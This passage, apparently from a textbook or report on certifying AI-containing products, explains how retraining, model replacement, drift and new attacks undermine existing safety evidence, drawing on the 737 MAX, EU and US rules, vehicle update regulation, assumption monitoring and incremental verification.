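A certificate covers one version of a product, used in stated conditions and examined against the attacks known at the time. The insulin pump can fall outside those limits in four ways. Its maker may retrain the dosing network, or the supplier of the chat assistant's language model may replace that model. The wearers or their sensors may gradually change, which engineers call drift. Someone may also find a new attack. Drift and new attacks leave the pump as the notified body examined it, so nobody has an obvious reason to review the evidence again.

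| Change | What someone has to redo | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| The maker retrains the dosing network | Tests and proofs about the network, and checks for poisoned records in the new data | The list of hazards, the proof about the guard that blocks insulin at low readings, tests of the sensor |
| The supplier replaces the assistant's model | Every test of the assistant's answers, including attempts to trick it | The requirement that it never recommends a dose, and evidence about the pump if the assistant cannot affect dosing |
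| The conditions of use drift | Estimates of failure rates, exposure ratings, evidence of sensor accuracy | Proofs, if the new readings stay inside the proved set and the model of the body still fits |
| Someone finds a new attack | Feasibility ratings, attack tests and the claims that depend on them | Failure rates in normal use, and proofs that already cover every input the attack can produce |

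Retraining invalidates less of this pump's evidence than a reader might infer from the table. The assurance case for doses at readings below 70 depends on claims about the guard, the sensor and the check for forged readings. None of these claims concerns the network's weights, so almost all of the case remains valid. A case about doses at a reading of 150, where the guard does nothing, would need new tests.

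### Why an old proof does not carry over

The two-neuron controller from the section on formal verification shows the problem with proofs. Its rescaled reading x runs from −1 to 3, and its dose is

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

The proof showed that the dose never exceeds 1.2 units. Suppose the maker retrains the controller on a year of new records, and the weight on the second term changes from 1 to 0.85. At a reading of 230, x is 3 and the dose is now 3 − 0.85 × 2, or 1.3 units, which is over the limit. The old proof is still correct for the original controller, but it doesn't apply to the retrained one.

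Repeating some of the old tests might not reveal this, because at readings up to 150 the second term is zero and every dose is the same as before.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Conventional software can have a similar problem, even though engineers can trace every line of it. The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed that the nose was too high. MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

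The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, found in 2019 that Boeing did not update some certification documents as MCAS changed, and that the documents did not evaluate MCAS as one complete function.

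Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", two classes below catastrophic. According to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the simulator tests behind this rating moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate a sensor fault that could cause the movement, so the test pilots did not face the other alarms that such a fault sets off. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false readings from a single sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died. The crashes had causes besides the change to MCAS. For example, investigators of the Lion Air crash found that a repair shop had calibrated the sensor wrongly.

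A team that retrains a neural network may change many limits at once without knowing which ones, unlike Boeing's engineers, who knew which limit they had raised. The team therefore has to measure the differences before it can report them to a certifier.

### Fast patches and slow certificates

Once attackers know about a weakness, users remain exposed while a certifier examines the patch. But an unexamined patch can cause harm even without an attacker. For example, a patch that makes the pump reject readings with the wrong timestamp may also make it reject genuine readings when the wearer's phone changes time zone.

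Learned components make this dilemma worse. A programmer can often fix a vulnerability in the radio software by changing a few lines, and most of the earlier evidence remains valid. But removing a blind spot from a neural network may require retraining, which invalidates the tests and proofs about the whole network.

*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on AI in medical devices, reports that the paperwork and costs of reassessing a changed model often lead manufacturers to sell devices with a fixed model. A fixed model is easier to certify, but it gets less accurate as patients and clinical practice change, and it keeps any blind spots it has.

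Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a software update does not usually count as a "substantial modification" if it keeps the product's purpose and adds no new security risk, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains. According to the European Commission's guidance of July 2026, a security update can still count as one, for example if it adds an interface that outsiders can reach. Even then, the maker need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

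The driverless forklift's camera network fails to see people in a certain printed jacket, so the maker retrains it to recognise them. Retraining adds no interface, so it could be a routine update under the Cyber Resilience Act. But it may also change how often the network misses people in ordinary clothes. That matters under machinery law, so a quick security decision does not settle whether the retrained forklift is safe. In the meantime, the maker could limit the forklift to walking speed near people, ideally using a slow mode tested before the first sale.

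The guidance also covers threats that change while the product stays the same. Orrick notes that makers must test regularly throughout the support period and review whether new threats or weaknesses require different tests. Most of the Act's duties apply only from December 2027.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) examines the Act's own definition of substantial modification. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. Under that definition, a change to a high-risk system already on sale is substantial if it was not foreseen in the first conformity assessment and either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. The changed system then counts as new and needs another assessment, though EU product guidance again lets the maker keep test results for unaffected aspects.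 Another company that makes such a change takes on the original maker's duties.

Planned changes do not count as substantial modifications. For example, the pump's maker could state in its technical file that it will retrain the network every year on records from the same types of sensor, and release the retrained network only if it passes the tests listed there. A yearly update within those limits would count as a planned change.

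*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail such a plan needs, and that the Act's concept of substantial modification has no direct equivalent in medical-device law. A vague plan could let a maker avoid scrutiny, while a very narrow one would make the exemption useless.

CERRE's examples show how uncertain the boundary is. In one, a retailer uses an AI system to rank job applicants. If the retailer also used it to assess existing employees for promotion, with new data and video analysis, that would probably be a substantial modification. It is less clear whether it would be one if the retailer retrained the system on the past year's applications, lowered the cut-off for the shortlist, or received a new underlying model from the supplier. Each of these could change who gets an interview. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing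 guidelines on what counts as substantial.

A harder example is a hospital with four AI systems from different suppliers. The first estimates how risky an operation will be, and the third uses that estimate to decide how sensitive a patient's alarms should be after surgery. The first supplier releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification, but some patients may now get a lower risk score and therefore less sensitive alarms. The alarm system may get worse even though nobody has changed it. The hospital is probably best placed to notice because it can see all four systems, but it would need advance notice of the update and a way to test the systems together.

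There is no record yet of how well the exemption works, because the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

### Change plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration has more experience. A predetermined change control plan, submitted as part of the maker's application for a medical device, lists future changes, describes how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses their effects. The maker can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan exactly (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). Devices approved through the FDA's premarket approval process must also remain safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

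Few makers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The share may rise, since the FDA authorised the first plan only in the third quarter of 2023 and finalised its guidance in December 2024. Dabek and colleagues could not identify why makers don't use the plans more. One likely obstacle is that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee when applying for authorisation.

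The plans are also hard for outsiders to judge. Only 72% of them had public information on all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the methods, the expected impact and how the maker would notify users.

Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease from chest scans, has been through such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares the new version with the original. Some of the researchers work for Fibresolve's maker. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on version 1 if these are missing. The plan required version 2 to meet the original accuracy targets, and the results to rule out a loss of ten percentage points compared with version 1.

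On the same 300 patients, version 2 detected 44.6% of those with the disease, compared with 41.0% for version 1. It correctly cleared 88.0% of the others, compared with 86.6%. The published figures imply that the two versions disagreed on ten patients and that version 2 was right about eight of them. The improvement is too small to be statistically convincing, but the plan required only that the update not perform much worse. The ten-point margin is generous. On its own, it would probably have passed a version that detected three fewer patients instead of three more, so the fixed accuracy targets are an important second check.

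The plans do not solve the problem of drift. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, notes that a gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event, so it does not appear in the FDA's database of adverse events.

### Software updates for vehicles

Car makers cannot opt out in the same way. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) sets rules for software updates, and itemis' *UNECE R156* explains that manufacturers must comply to get type approval. They need a certified system for managing updates, and the certificate is valid for at most three years, according to slides by Intecs Solutions (2021). For every update, including those a workshop installs by cable, the manufacturer must assess whether the existing approval still holds or needs an extension.

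Each regulated system in the car has an identifier, the RXSWIN, that shows which approved software it runs. UL's *Software update management systems* gives the example of an identifier for the steering software. An inspector can read the identifier from the car and check the approval. This shows which version a certificate covers, but not whether a new version is safe. For a learned component, the record must also include the weights to identify the version.

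The rules have worked less smoothly across borders. Zastrow (2021), of the car maker Stellantis, called for countries to harmonise their laws so that updates affecting an approval could also reach cars already on the road. Meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs show that some governments have opposed automatic recognition of each other's management-system certificates. The site also shows that in May 2026 a working group was still discussing how to apply the identifier to separate components and how to number approvals after an update.

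The new UN rules for driverless vehicles depend even more on what happens after approval. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum adopted them on 24 June. But the group that drafted them lists system updates as a topic for future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Monitoring the assumptions

All these legal answers apply when somebody makes a change. Drift can happen without one, so the maker has to monitor the assumptions in its assurance case to notice it. Kapusta and colleagues would make any declaration of assurance conditional on such monitoring, with new checks at intervals or after particular events. In the framework of Abeywickrama and colleagues, a violated assumption would automatically reopen the claim that depends on it.

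The pump's case assumes that a sensor reading is at most ten units too high. Suppose this assumption normally fails for one reading in 10,000, but for one in 1,000 with a new batch of sensors. A wearer using the new batch who checks one reading a day with an accurate blood test would see a failure about once every three years. If 1,000 such wearers do this and the maker collects the results, it should see about seven failures a week instead of the normal 0.7. An alarm set at four failures a week would catch the bad batch in its first week 92% of the time and give a false alarm about once every three years.

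This works because a blood test provides the right answer to compare against, which a camera in use usually lacks. Monitoring also provides little information about a new attack until someone uses it, so the maker still needs to update its threat analysis.

### Checking only what changed

After an update, engineers would like to repeat only the affected checks. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey that found that people mostly maintain safety cases by hand, at high cost and with frequent errors. The survey also found that analyses of a change tend to be too pessimistic, so engineers redo work that was still valid. In the hospital example, by contrast, everyone checks too little.

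After a neural network is updated, the old proof no longer applies, but a verifier can reuse some of its earlier work. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that starts from the way the verifier split the old problem into cases. On average, the method was 3.8 times as fast as verifying from scratch for aircraft collision-avoidance networks and 2.4 times as fast for small image classifiers. The updates tested included storing the weights less precisely, which changes a network much less than retraining on new data might.

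Another option is to prove the property for a whole range of weights before any update. In the two-neuron controller, suppose retraining may change only the weights on the two terms, each by at most a fraction δ. The dose is highest at a reading of 230, where it can reach

3(1 + δ) − 2(1 − δ) = 1 + 5δ.

This stays within 1.2 units if δ is at most 0.04, so the maker could change either weight by up to 4% without a new proof. The permitted range would probably be much smaller in a large network, because small changes in many weights can add up from layer to layer. It might be too small for useful retraining.

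Any such limit has to be measured from the verified version rather than the most recent one. Two successive updates of 4% could raise the controller's highest dose to 1.4 units, even though each update looked acceptable on its own. The same applies to a margin for accuracy, so it makes sense to compare each new version with the original, as Fibresolve's maker did.
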